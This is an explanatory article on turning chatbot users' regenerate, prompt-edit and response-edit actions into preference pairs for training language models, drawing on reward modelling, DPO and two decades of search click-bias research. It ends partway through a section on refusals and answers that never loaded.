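# Regenerate and edit actions as implicit preference data for language models

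## What are regenerate and edit actions, and how do they become training data?

People often don't accept a language model's first answer. They press a button for another one, reword the request and try again, or fix the answer by hand. Chatbots, writing assistants and code editors can log these actions, and the companies behind them can turn the logs into examples of better and worse answers for training the next version of the model. The companies infer users' preferences from this behaviour, so users don't have to state them. Search engines have long used clicks in much the same way to infer which results people find useful.

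The data costs little to collect and comes from people who want the answer for their own purposes. It is also ambiguous, because someone may ask for a second answer because the first was bad or just to see what else comes out, and the log records the same button press in both cases.

### Three things a user can do with an answer

Regenerating can produce a different answer because the model generates text partly at random. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. After "The boiler has", it might pick "stopped" on one run and "broken" on the next. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers diverge. The probability that the model writes a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

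To regenerate, or retry, is to ask for another answer to the same prompt, and each answer is called an attempt. Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), Amazon Web Services' guidance for people who build chat interfaces, distinguishes this from typing "try again". The typed phrase is a new prompt, and the model's input now includes the failed attempt, so the next answer is no longer sampled from the same probabilities. In Amazon's design, the new attempt replaces the old one, and the system removes every later message in the conversation. Users can also regenerate an answer they stopped partway, which leaves the developer with a fragment to compare with a full answer.

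When a user edits a prompt, the model answers the new version, so the old and new answers respond to different prompts. Many people make the correction in a follow-up message instead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot it just drew, which implies that the plot was unsatisfactory.

A response edit is a user's change to the model's output, such as rewriting the second sentence of a drafted email before sending it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study these edits in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, with writing assistants and coding agents in mind. Users of these tools need a finished text or a working program and will fix one that is nearly good.

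Users of general chatbots often reword their requests and ask follow-up questions, and most of these chatbots offer a regenerate button. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents that in May 2023 ChatGPT also asked users, after a regeneration, whether the new answer was better, worse or the same. The developer gets a stated comparison if the user answers, and only the button press otherwise. In character chat apps, where people talk with an invented persona, users have less reason to edit replies because they don't need the text elsewhere, so regenerating is the natural way to show dissatisfaction. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trains such characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, lists regenerating among the behaviours that indicate what users think of a reply.

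### What a log can hold

A useful record of a session includes the prompt, every attempt in order, how long each stayed on screen, which attempt was showing when the user moved on, and the text the user kept. Recording which attempt was showing matters because some interfaces let the user page back to earlier ones. If a user returns to the first attempt and continues from there, a rule that treats the latest attempt as the preferred one labels the preference backwards.

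Logs can record much more than this. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid workers to question language models while a website recorded their mouse position and, through the webcam, their gaze about every tenth of a second. A classifier using features from those traces picked the answer the worker preferred out of two in 64% of cases, against about 55% for models that had only the text. The answers were hard to tell apart because they came from strong models on topics the workers did not know well. Even so, the improvement is modest for such detailed tracking, and ordinary products record far less.

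Ordinary products most easily miss what users do with an answer after they leave the chat. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, a 2026 paper on a creative AI assistant, reports that when users exported their work and left the chat, the export was recorded under a different session identifier. Session-level accounting therefore counted these users as having given up, which inflated the measured abandonment rate of 59.5%. The remedy was to attach an identifier from the original request to the export. No such remedy exists when a user pastes a draft into an email program and rewrites it there, so the answer looks unedited to the developer.

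### How a preference pair trains a model

The standard unit of preference training is the preference pair: one prompt x, two answers, and a mark on the one somebody preferred. Usually a paid annotator supplies the mark. To learn from many such pairs, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score r(x,y), its reward, and that the better-scored answer tends to win. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact:

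P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 0.73, and a lead of three raises it to 0.95. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero. When a person prefers the lower-scored answer, the formula can explain it only by the scores being close. It has no term for which answer came first or whether the person read both.

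A reward model is a network that learns r. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and train it to make the marked winners score higher. Nie and colleagues use the loss

−log σ(r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected))

which is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point. Training pushes the scores in whatever direction lowers that number.

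Logs often contain only one answer and what happened next, not a pair of answers to compare. A reward model can still learn from this by making a yes-or-no prediction about what follows an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one to estimate the chance that a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Nie and colleagues trained another to predict whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. A model can be trained in the same way to predict whether the user will regenerate an answer. Labels like these, which developers derive by rule from logged behaviour, are called pseudo-labels.

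The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. A product can do this live, using N times the computation, or a developer can do it offline and train the language model on the selected answers, as Han and colleagues did with N = 4. Either way, the procedure selects for the reward model's mistakes as well as its good judgements, because an answer it overrates is more likely to be selected.

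Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It starts from a familiar goal: raise the reward, but keep the model close to a frozen reference copy π_ref, with a constant β that sets how costly it is to stray. The best possible model for that goal has a known form,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the Z(x) terms cancel, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains contains only probabilities that the model itself can compute. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) state it in *DRIFT*, is the average over all pairs of

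−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference copy, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β = 0.1.

In this loss, Z(x) cancels only if both answers share a prompt. Two attempts at the same prompt meet this condition, but the answers before and after a prompt edit don't, unless the developer treats them as if they answered the same request. A response edit shares the prompt, but the model wrote only one of the two texts, and Misra and colleagues point out that this changes both the theory and the results in practice.

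The loss also weights some pairs more than others. Each pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−margin), where the margin is the quantity inside σ in the loss. This weight is 0.12 when the model favours the marked winner by a margin of 2, and 0.88 when it favours the other answer by the same margin. Pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking therefore get the most weight, which helps when the labels are correct. But the loss can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a hard one, so a mislabelled pair gets the most weight when the model already had the order right.

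### Why not just ask?

Microsoft's guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* defines explicit feedback as information users intentionally provide to improve the system, and implicit feedback as information the system gathers from what users do. By these definitions, retries and edits are implicit feedback, while thumbs and star ratings are explicit. The terms are used inconsistently for borderline cases. Han and colleagues call heart emojis implicit, though a user who taps one is plainly expressing a judgement.

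The usual complaint about explicit feedback is that hardly anyone gives it, and one figure is often repeated as evidence. Chang and colleagues write that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down, citing Wang and colleagues, who give the figure but report no measurement behind it. The only reference in Wang and colleagues' sentence is attached to the remark that most users are passive consumers. It is a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, which sells software that analyses implicit feedback. A directory entry for the product, *Nebuly*, advertises "100x more implicit feedback", so the company has a commercial interest in the figure for explicit feedback being low.

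Measured rates exist, and they depend heavily on what one counts. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sampled 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google between March and May 2025. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, spread over 2% of conversations. At Meta AI, Han and colleagues found heart emojis on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, so a thousand of them take a million messages to collect. A much higher rate comes from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. There, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users gave at least one thumb, yet thumbs up landed on only 2.6% of the bot's messages and thumbs down on 2.2%. (In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey 76% of 526 respondents had used ChatGPT's thumbs, but the survey set out to find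 people who had given feedback.)

The 1–3% figure is therefore believable as a share of messages or conversations. Both papers give it as a share of users, but no measurement here supports that, and for BlenderBot 3 it is off by a factor of ten or more.

Ratings are rare, and they may also be unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, warns that people who click thumbs up or down are self-selected and that the exchanges they rate may differ from ordinary use. Langfuse, a company that makes logging tools, says ratings skew towards unhappy users, although on BlenderBot 3 thumbs up slightly outnumbered thumbs down.

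Behavioural feedback is far more plentiful than explicit ratings. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in the wording of about 8% of users' turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted feedback from 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. Retries and edits need no language analysis, and they come from the people the product is for. Paid annotators follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not match what everyday users care about. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports that at Chai, a character chat company, reward models built on star ratings lengthened conversations much less than models built on whether the user carried on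 and did not retry.

Implicit feedback is still not a representative sample, because people who press regenerate are also self-selected. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes this difficulty for copying. A copy appears in the log only if the user likes the answer and also acts on it, so a missing copy may or may not indicate dislike. Nie and colleagues had millions of real conversations to draw on, but they still used annotators' comparisons as their main reward because the behavioural signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering.

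### One session and the labels in it

In an invented example, a user types, "Write a short email asking my landlord, Mr Hughes, to fix the boiler." The user regenerates attempt 1 after 4 seconds and attempt 2 after 11 seconds. Attempt 3 reads, "Dear Mr Hughes, the boiler has stopped working. Could you send someone at your earliest convenience?" The user replaces "at your earliest convenience" with "before Friday", copies the email and closes the window 50 seconds after attempt 3 appeared.

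A developer could extract all of the following from that minute of behaviour.

| Label | What has to be true for it to hold |
|---|---|
| Attempts 1 and 2 are bad, because the user regenerated them | The user pressed the button out of dislike, not from curiosity or by mistake |
| Attempt 3 is good, because the user stopped there | Stopping means satisfaction, not fatigue or lack of time |
| Attempt 3 beats attempt 2 | The user compared them, and would have gone back to attempt 2 had it been better |
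| Attempt 3 beats attempt 1 | The user read attempt 1 in 4 seconds and still remembered it two answers later |
| Attempt 2 beats attempt 1 | Later attempts are better than earlier ones, even when the user rejected both |
| The edited email beats attempt 3 | The edit made a better answer to this prompt, and did not just add a fact the prompt left out |
| The edited email beats attempts 1 and 2 | Preferences chain: what beats attempt 3 also beats everything that attempt 3 beat |
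| The edited email is the text the model should have written | The user edited until the email was right, not until it was good enough to send |
| Attempt 3 has a cost of 4 changed words out of 16 | The amount of editing measures how far the answer fell short |
| Attempt 3 is the best attempt, because it stayed on screen longest | Screen time is reading time, and people read longer what they like |
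| The copied email is good | People copy only what they like |
| Attempt 3 is bad, because no message followed within ten minutes | Satisfied people keep talking |

Misra and colleagues use three of these together. They treat the edited text as the winner of a pair and as a target to imitate, and they compute a penalty from the number of changed pieces of words, rather than whole words. They acknowledge that a user may only partly improve a draft, in which case imitation copies the remaining faults, though the pair is still correctly ordered. The screen-time label has a more obvious flaw, because the user spent part of those 50 seconds typing "before Friday". For this reason, Chang and colleagues compute a separate reading time that excludes periods when they estimate a worker was typing or filling in ratings.

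Some of the labels contradict each other, because the user stopping at attempt 3 can be taken as a sign that it was good or that it was bad. The negative reading comes from character chat, where a user who goes silent may be bored. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) likewise used whether the person replied at all as a training signal. The negative reading makes no sense for an email to a landlord. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) notes that users often end the conversation once they are satisfied, and attributes to this the fact that only 1.25% of their messages contain positive feedback. The same event therefore needs opposite labels in different products, and perhaps for different requests within one product.

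Counting the labels also overstates the evidence. Three attempts and an edited email make six preference pairs, but the user made only three decisions, pressing regenerate twice and editing once. If the user pressed regenerate out of curiosity, five of the six pairs lose their support, and collecting more sessions from equally curious people would not average out the error. The remaining pair compares the edited email with attempt 3, and the edit only added a deadline that the user had never mentioned. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to invent deadlines.

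## What did web search learn about inferring preferences from clicks?

Search engineers faced the same ambiguity two decades earlier. A user might click a link because the page looks useful, because nothing else on the list looks better, or because the link comes first. Search was easier to study than chat because researchers could reorder the results without the user noticing and track where the user looked before clicking.

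### Turning clicks into pairs

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims trained a ranking function on clicks. He first explained why a click is not an absolute measure of a result's quality. An earlier search engine at Carnegie Mellon University had used three ranking methods that human judges found to differ substantially in quality. Yet the average position of the links users clicked was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Joachims attributed this to users scanning roughly the first ten links and clicking the most promising, however good or bad those ten are.

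He therefore looked at what users passed over. Suppose a page lists seven results and the user clicks results 1, 3 and 5. If people read from top to bottom, this user saw result 2 before clicking result 3 and chose not to click it, which suggests that result 3 looked better than result 2. By the same reasoning, result 5 looked better than results 2 and 4. That makes three preference pairs:

3 > 2, 5 > 2, 5 > 4

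The rule, which later papers call "Click > Skip Above", pairs every clicked result with every unclicked result above it. The click on result 1 produces no pair because no result ranks above it. Results 6 and 7 appear in no pair, because the user may never have looked at them.

To learn from such pairs, Joachims gave each result d for a query q a score w·Φ(q,d). Φ is a list of features, such as how well the page's title matches the query, and w is a list of weights to learn. His method, the Ranking SVM, finds the weights that minimise

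½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w·Φ(q,dᵢ) ≥ w·Φ(q,dⱼ) + 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

for every pair in which dᵢ beat dⱼ. The winner should lead by at least one point, and ξᵢⱼ measures by how much it falls short. The constant C sets how heavily shortfalls count against keeping the weights small. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the penalty here drops to exactly zero once the winner leads by a full point.

About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Joachims's experimental search engine for three weeks and supplied 260 queries with at least one click. Joachims then compared the learned ranking with Google's by merging the two into one list, so that however far down users read, they had seen almost equal numbers of links from each. Position therefore favoured neither ranking, and users couldn't tell which ranking a link came from. They clicked more of the learned ranking's links on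 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, while the other 46 ended in a tie or without clicks. The difference is statistically significant, but the group was small and unusually uniform. Many of its searches were for scientific material, and the learned weights favoured a library of research papers.

Joachims also added 50 artificial pairs for every clicked page, each placing that page above a random candidate, to stabilise the learning and keep the new ranking fairly close to the original ones. Skip-above pairs need something like this to offset them because each puts a lower result above a higher one, so a function that reversed every list would satisfy them all. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, warn that training on these pairs tends to teach the reverse of the existing ranking.

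### Where people looked before they clicked

The scheme depends on users seeing the results they skip. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tested whether they do with an eye tracker. In phase one, 34 Cornell undergraduates answered ten questions using Google with any queries they liked. For five questions, they had to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The tracker produced usable data for 29 of the students.

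For phase two, the researchers recruited 22 more students and gave them the same questions. Some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two results swapped, and others saw the whole list in reverse order. A server between the students and Google made the changes, and none of the students suspected anything when asked afterwards.

To find out which results deserved the clicks, separate judges ranked the abstracts on each results page by how promising they looked. An abstract is the title, snippet and address shown for each link. In phase one, when two judges each had a preference between two abstracts, they agreed 89.5% of the time. That figure is a rough upper limit on the accuracy of any rule that infers preferences from behaviour.

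The students mostly read downwards. Before clicking result 3, they had looked at result 2 in 82.6% of cases and at result 1 in 73.9%. The assumption that they had seen the results above a click is weaker further down the page, since before clicking result 5 they had looked at result 1 in only 54.5% of cases. Tracker error explains some of these gaps, as the tracker registered a look at the top result before only 90.6% of the clicks on it. Still, users sometimes skip a result without having seen it. Students had looked at the result just below the one they clicked about half the time, and rarely at anything further down.

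### Trust bias and quality bias

The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the top one far more. This would be reasonable if Google usually put the better result first. To check, Joachims and colleagues grouped the clicks by which of the two results the judges thought more relevant. The table leaves out cases where a student clicked both or neither.

| List shown in phase two | Judges' view | Clicked only the top result | Clicked only the one below it |
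|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Top result more relevant | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Result below more relevant | 5 | 2 |
| Normal | Equally relevant | 9 | 1 |
| Swapped | Top result more relevant | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Result below more relevant | 10 | 7 |
| Swapped | Equally relevant | 11 | 3 |

The more relevant result received a larger share of single clicks when it was on top, which suggests that order influenced clicks. In the normal lists, it received 19 of 20 single clicks when it was on top, but only 2 of 7 when it was in the position below. In the swapped lists, it received 15 of 16 when it was on top and 7 of 17 when it was below. When the judges saw no difference in relevance, the top result still received 20 of 24 single clicks.

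Seven clicks are a small sample for a percentage, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. Joachims, Granka and colleagues returned to the data in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007) and found p = 0.003 for the normal lists and the same value for the swapped ones.

Joachims and colleagues named this effect trust bias: people click the top result partly because the search engine put it at the top. The counts show that position matters, but not that trust is the reason. In phase one, only 56.8% of clicks on the top result came after the student had looked at the second. Many students may have taken the first acceptable link without comparing it with any other. The 2007 article is more careful and offers trust as a conjecture.

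A later experiment also suggests that the effect varies. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated a closely related study with 25 students in Germany, using the same three list orders. Position still influenced where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance decided what they clicked. A difference in who rated the results might explain part of this. The American judges had not chosen any of the links, but the German students rated the results themselves after finishing each task, so they may have rated a link highly because they had already chosen it.

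The reversed lists tested whether people lower their standards when the choices get worse. The researchers measured each clicked abstract by its place in the judges' ordering, where 1 is best, and left out clicks below position 5. The average was 2.67 in the normal and swapped lists and 3.27 in the reversed ones. Students who saw a worse selection therefore clicked worse results. This is called quality bias, which means that a choice depends on how good the other options are. Students given the reversed lists also read further down and clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80.

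Either bias alone makes a click unreliable evidence that a result is relevant. Users may click a mediocre result only because it is at the top or because the results around it are weak, and the log doesn't directly measure how much they trusted the engine or how good the whole list was.

Skip-above pairs avoid much of this bias. The rule produces a pair only when a user skips a higher result and clicks a lower one, so any tendency to click higher results works against the preference it records. Both results also come from the same list, so a poor list affects both sides of the comparison, and a user can still prefer result 5 to result 4 when neither is good.

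### Which rules recovered real preferences

The researchers tried five rules and checked how often the resulting pairs matched the judges' preferences. In the table below, the example pairs are for a user who clicks results 1, 3 and 5 in that order. The other columns give the percentage of pairs that matched, with 95% margins of error.

| Rule | Pairs from the example | Phase one | Phase two, normal | Phase two, reversed |
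|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | 3 > 2, 5 > 2, 5 > 4 | 80.8 ± 3.6 | 88.0 ± 9.5 | 83.0 ± 6.7 |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 5 > 2, 5 > 4 | 83.1 ± 3.8 | 89.7 ± 9.8 | 84.6 ± 6.9 |
| Click > Earlier Click | 3 > 1, 5 > 1, 5 > 3 | 67.2 ± 12.3 | 75.0 ± 25.8 | 28.6 ± 27.5 |
| Click > Skip Previous | 3 > 2, 5 > 4 | 82.3 ± 7.3 | 88.9 ± 24.1 | 79.5 ± 15.4 |
| Click > No-Click Next | 1 > 2, 3 > 4, 5 > 6 | 84.1 ± 4.9 | 75.6 ± 14.5 | 70.0 ± 15.7 |

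"Click > Skip Above" agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time in phase one, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Reversing the list of results did not significantly change the strategy's agreement rate. Using only the final click did slightly better, probably because people who keep clicking haven't yet found what they want.

The clicks matched the judges on 80.8% of pairs, and the judges matched each other on 89.5%, which gives a rough idea of the label noise. If every pair has one correct order and the judges make independent errors, each judge must be right about 94% of the time to produce that level of agreement. For the clicks to match such judges 80.8% of the time, about 85% of the click pairs must be correct, which leaves 15% mislabelled. Some of those 15% may be correct after all, because the person who clicked may have wanted something that the judges didn't.

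"Click > Earlier Click" is the closest of the five to the assumption that a language model's later attempt is better than an earlier one, and it did worst. Agreement was 67.2% in phase one and 28.6% when the order was reversed. The margin of error on the reversed figure is wide enough to include 50%, but the drop from normal to reversed lists within phase two is statistically significant.

The rule did worse on the reversed list, even though the better results were at the bottom and someone clicking steadily downwards would have reached better results as they went. Joachims and colleagues suggest that the poor list made students look around more before choosing, so their first click was already well informed. If they clicked the best option first and the next best afterwards, later clicks would be worse.

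These figures compare the clicks with judgements of abstracts. The judges also assessed the full pages from phase two, and agreement with "Click > Earlier Click" was higher for these, at 64.3% across the three list orders compared with 46.9% for abstracts. A user who opens a page, finds it disappointing and goes back for another has learned something the abstract didn't show. People who regenerate an answer have usually had a chance to read it, so the comparison with full pages is the better guide to their behaviour. But its margin of error is 15.4 points, so the rule may be no better than chance. For "Click > Skip Above", agreement fell from 83.1% with abstracts to 78.2% with full pages.

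### When agreement only reflects the existing ranking

The rule "Click > No-Click Next" had the highest agreement on the phase-one data, at 84.1%, but it isn't the best rule. It prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one directly below it, so it always favors the higher-ranked result. Google had already sorted the results by estimated relevance, so these preferences are often correct whatever the user does.

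Joachims and colleagues calculated that the rule would still agree with the judges 62.4% of the time if users always blindly clicked the top link. The rule's 84.1% agreement should therefore be compared with 62.4%, not with the 50% expected from guessing. In the reversed lists, where the displayed order no longer helped, agreement was 70.0%.

A developer who checked only the overall agreement would pick the wrong rule. That rule's pairs would also be of little use for training, because they all confirm the order that the engine already produces. But pairs from "Click > Skip Above" always contradict the displayed order, so a user who blindly clicks the top link generates none, and the rule's 80.8% agreement is not a result of Google's good ranking. The drawback is that training on these pairs tends to reverse the ranking, as Chapelle and Zhang describe.

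The same check applies to preference pairs from a chatbot. Before trusting a rule's accuracy, one should ask how accurate it would be if users acted at random. When successive attempts are drawn from the same probabilities, neither is better on average, so the rule "later beats earlier" would be right half the time. This makes a real effect easier to recognise than in search. But a user who presses regenerate at random contributes only noise, whereas a user who clicks blindly in search still contributes mostly correct pairs.

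### The examination hypothesis

Pair rules discard most of the log, since many clicks produce no pair. An alternative is to model why a click happens. Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno (2007), in *Predicting Clicks*, wanted to estimate how often people would click a new search advertisement, and they split the probability in two:

P(click) = P(seen) × P(judged relevant, if seen)

The examination hypothesis says that users click a result when they see it and find it relevant. Suppose 90% of users see the top result and 20% of those find it relevant, so it gets 18 clicks per hundred searches. If 30% see the fourth result and half of those find it relevant, it gets only 15 clicks, even though it is the better result. Dividing each result's click rate by its chance of being seen corrects the order, giving 0.20 for the top result and 0.50 for the fourth. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent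 Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) describes how engineers use estimates of the chance of being seen to reweight clicks in training.

A log records only the click rate, which is the chance that a user sees a result multiplied by the chance that they click it once they have seen it. Fifteen clicks per hundred could mean that few people saw an excellent result or that many saw a poor one. Richardson and colleagues proposed separating visibility from relevance by showing the same advertisement in different positions. Its relevance stays fixed, so any change in clicks must come from how many people see it.

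That inference needs three simplifying assumptions, which Richardson and colleagues state. They assume that people click only on advertisements they have seen, that the chance of seeing an advertisement depends only on its position, and that once someone has seen it, its position doesn't affect whether they click. Trust bias contradicts the third assumption, because it makes people more willing to click a top result even after they have seen the alternative. Correcting for visibility alone would therefore leave part of the position effect in the data.

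Neighbouring results cause trouble as well. If an excellent result comes first, many users click it and never look further. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations of the clicks that followed. The best account of the early positions was the cascade model, in which people read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result. If rᵢ is the chance that a user finds result i worthwhile, then

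P(click on result i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

If users read three results from the top and stop at their first click, and each result has a 50% chance of being clicked when a user reaches it, the third gets an average of 12.5 clicks per hundred searches. If the top result's chance rises to 90%, the third gets 2.5, although the third result itself hasn't changed.

The cascade model allows only one click per search. Chapelle and Zhang extended it by separating the appeal of a link from satisfaction with the page behind it. In their model, a user who clicks and is disappointed may continue down the list. They tested it on 58 million search sessions, and predictions were best when they assumed that a user who isn't yet satisfied goes on to the next result 90% of the time.

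All these models treat a result's relevance to a query as fixed, but Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, found that it varies between users. They looked at advertisements that users had almost certainly seen, because they had clicked something lower down. Relative to the model's predictions, such an advertisement drew 2.69 times as many clicks when the user had also clicked one above it. Their explanation is that people type the same words for different purposes. Someone who searches for "Canon S90" to buy the camera will find several advertisements useful, while someone who only wants to read about it will skip them all. A result that one user skips may be good for another, and so may an answer that one user regenerates.

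### From a list of links to a series of answers

*Position bias in features* (2024) notes that the "click" in the examination hypothesis can represent any desired user action, which for a chatbot might be keeping or copying an answer. A user who keeps an answer because it is good must have both read it and liked it.

Quality bias should carry over too. A user who has rejected two terrible attempts may accept a mediocre third, just as the students accepted weaker links from the reversed lists. So "attempt 3 beats attempt 2" is a safer label than "attempt 3 is good", though it still depends on the user having compared the two attempts.

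That comparison is harder in a chat window. A search page shows the clicked and skipped links together, but chat attempts arrive one after another. In designs like Amazon's, the new attempt replaces the old one, so the user has to compare the new answer with their memory of the old one. The 2007 article looked at people who had moved on to a new query and could no longer see the earlier results. It suggests that comparing from memory made the resulting preferences less reliable.

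Chatbots also have no fixed list of results. In search, the eighth result exists even if a user never scrolls down to it, and another user may click it, but a chatbot writes a fourth attempt only when someone asks for one. The people who ask have already turned down three, so they are likely to be pickier than average or to have harder requests. The cascade model, in which a user stops at the first worthwhile option, fits this quite well. The usual way of separating visibility from quality doesn't, because it needs the same item to appear in different positions for many users, and a chatbot normally writes an answer once, for one person, in one position. A developer could pool the data for all first attempts, all second attempts and so on, but would then be comparing different groups of people.

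Trust bias may take a different form with regenerated answers. Search users know that the top result is the engine's recommendation. Attempts sampled from the same model aren't ranked, but a user could reasonably suppose that the newest one is an improvement. If so, trust bias would favour the latest answer rather than the first, and the latest is also the one that simple labelling rules mark as the winner.

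Search researchers are having to adapt to changes in page layout. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues argue in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks* that models built on simple position effects or a strict reading order fit modern interfaces poorly. Many results pages now begin with a written answer. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 36 people using pages with an AI-generated summary above ten ordinary links. The top left of the page still drew the most attention, as in older studies, but people engaged significantly more with the summary than with the links.

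Someone who finds their answer in such a summary may click nothing. This was already a problem in 2005, when about 40% of the queries in phase two led to no click and some of the questions were simple enough that a snippet could have contained the answer. In a chatbot it is the normal case, because satisfied users often just leave. Anyone who wants another answer has to press a button or type something, so the log records dissatisfaction more reliably than satisfaction.

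## Why do people press regenerate?

People often press regenerate because they are dissatisfied with the first answer. They also press it because the model refused their request, the answer never loaded, they are curious what else the model might write, they want several versions to choose from, or they want to check whether the answer stays the same. In several of these cases, the first answer may have been good.

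There is little evidence on how often each motive applies. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that 62.9% of the 526 ChatGPT users they surveyed had at some time told OpenAI whether a regenerated answer was better or worse. So most respondents had regenerated an answer, but the paper reports motives only for written comments. Most of what researchers know about the motives for regenerating comes from studies of related topics, such as complaints about ChatGPT, AI companions and image generators. Posts on OpenAI's user forum add some first-hand reports.

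### Bad answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, recruited 107 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person submitted conversations from their last 30 days of ChatGPT use that contained an unsatisfactory answer. For each such answer, they said what was wrong with it, identified the later prompt in which they had tried to fix the problem, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that had worked. They submitted 511 answers, of which the researchers kept 377 from 94 people. All the answers came from GPT-3.5, so the frequencies below describe a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

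The most common complaint, at 32%, was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the person wanted. Another 21% of complaints were about answers that were too general or unoriginal, 20% were about format or tone, and 16% were about accuracy. Inaccuracy bothered people most, with an average severity of 6.5 out of 10.

| Reaction to the bad answer | Share of reactions | Average effectiveness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
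| Spell out the request in more detail | 38.4% | 6.04 |
| Nothing | 34.4% | – |
| Point out or correct the error | 15.3% | 4.19 |
| Repeat the prompt, or ask for "more" or "another" | 9.4% | 4.04 |
| Change the task or split it up | 2.5% | 5.17 |

Few people repeated their request, and those who did were dissatisfied with the results. Reusing the same prompt or a light paraphrase scored 4.45, while asking for "more" or "another" scored 3.06. Spelling out the request was the only tactic that solved the problem in more than half of cases (67%). That fits the most common complaint. If a prompt leaves out something the model needs to know, another random answer to the same prompt will usually lack it too. Regenerating is more likely to help when the model could have answered well and the first sample was unlucky.

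These figures are the study's closest evidence on whether regenerating fixes a bad answer. The researchers identified tactics from people's later prompts, and pressing the regenerate button doesn't create a prompt. Typing the same request again, unlike regenerating, keeps the failed answer in the model's input, so the button might work better or worse than 4.45 suggests.

Kim and colleagues also compared people by how much they said they knew about language models. People who reported low knowledge repeated themselves in 14.5% of their reactions and rated the results 2.37 on average, compared with 6.1% and 5.06 for people who reported high knowledge. The researchers suggest that knowledgeable users have a better sense of when repeating is worthwhile. The samples are small, with 19 repeats in one group and 16 in the other, but if the difference is real, retry logs overrepresent the people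 who benefit least from retrying.

According to the paper's abstract, 72% of dissatisfaction remained unresolved "even when using tactics", but this share includes the third of cases in which people tried nothing. The results section gives a success rate of 58% for tactics. Since people tried something in 66% of cases, that would mean they resolved 38% of the problems, not the 28% that the paper gives. A success rate of 42% would produce 28%, so the researchers may have swapped successes and failures. Either way, most of the problems went unresolved.

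The study's more basic limit as evidence about motives is that it included only dissatisfied people, because the researchers asked only for bad answers. They also discarded conversations held for fun or testing, and complaints about error messages. These choices suited their purpose, but removed the people most likely to regenerate out of curiosity or because of a technical fault.

### Refusals and answers that never loaded

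Refusals made up only 5% of the complaints that Kim and colleagues collected, but people rated their severity at 6.4, almost as high as that of inaccuracies. People often responded to refusals by ending the conversation.

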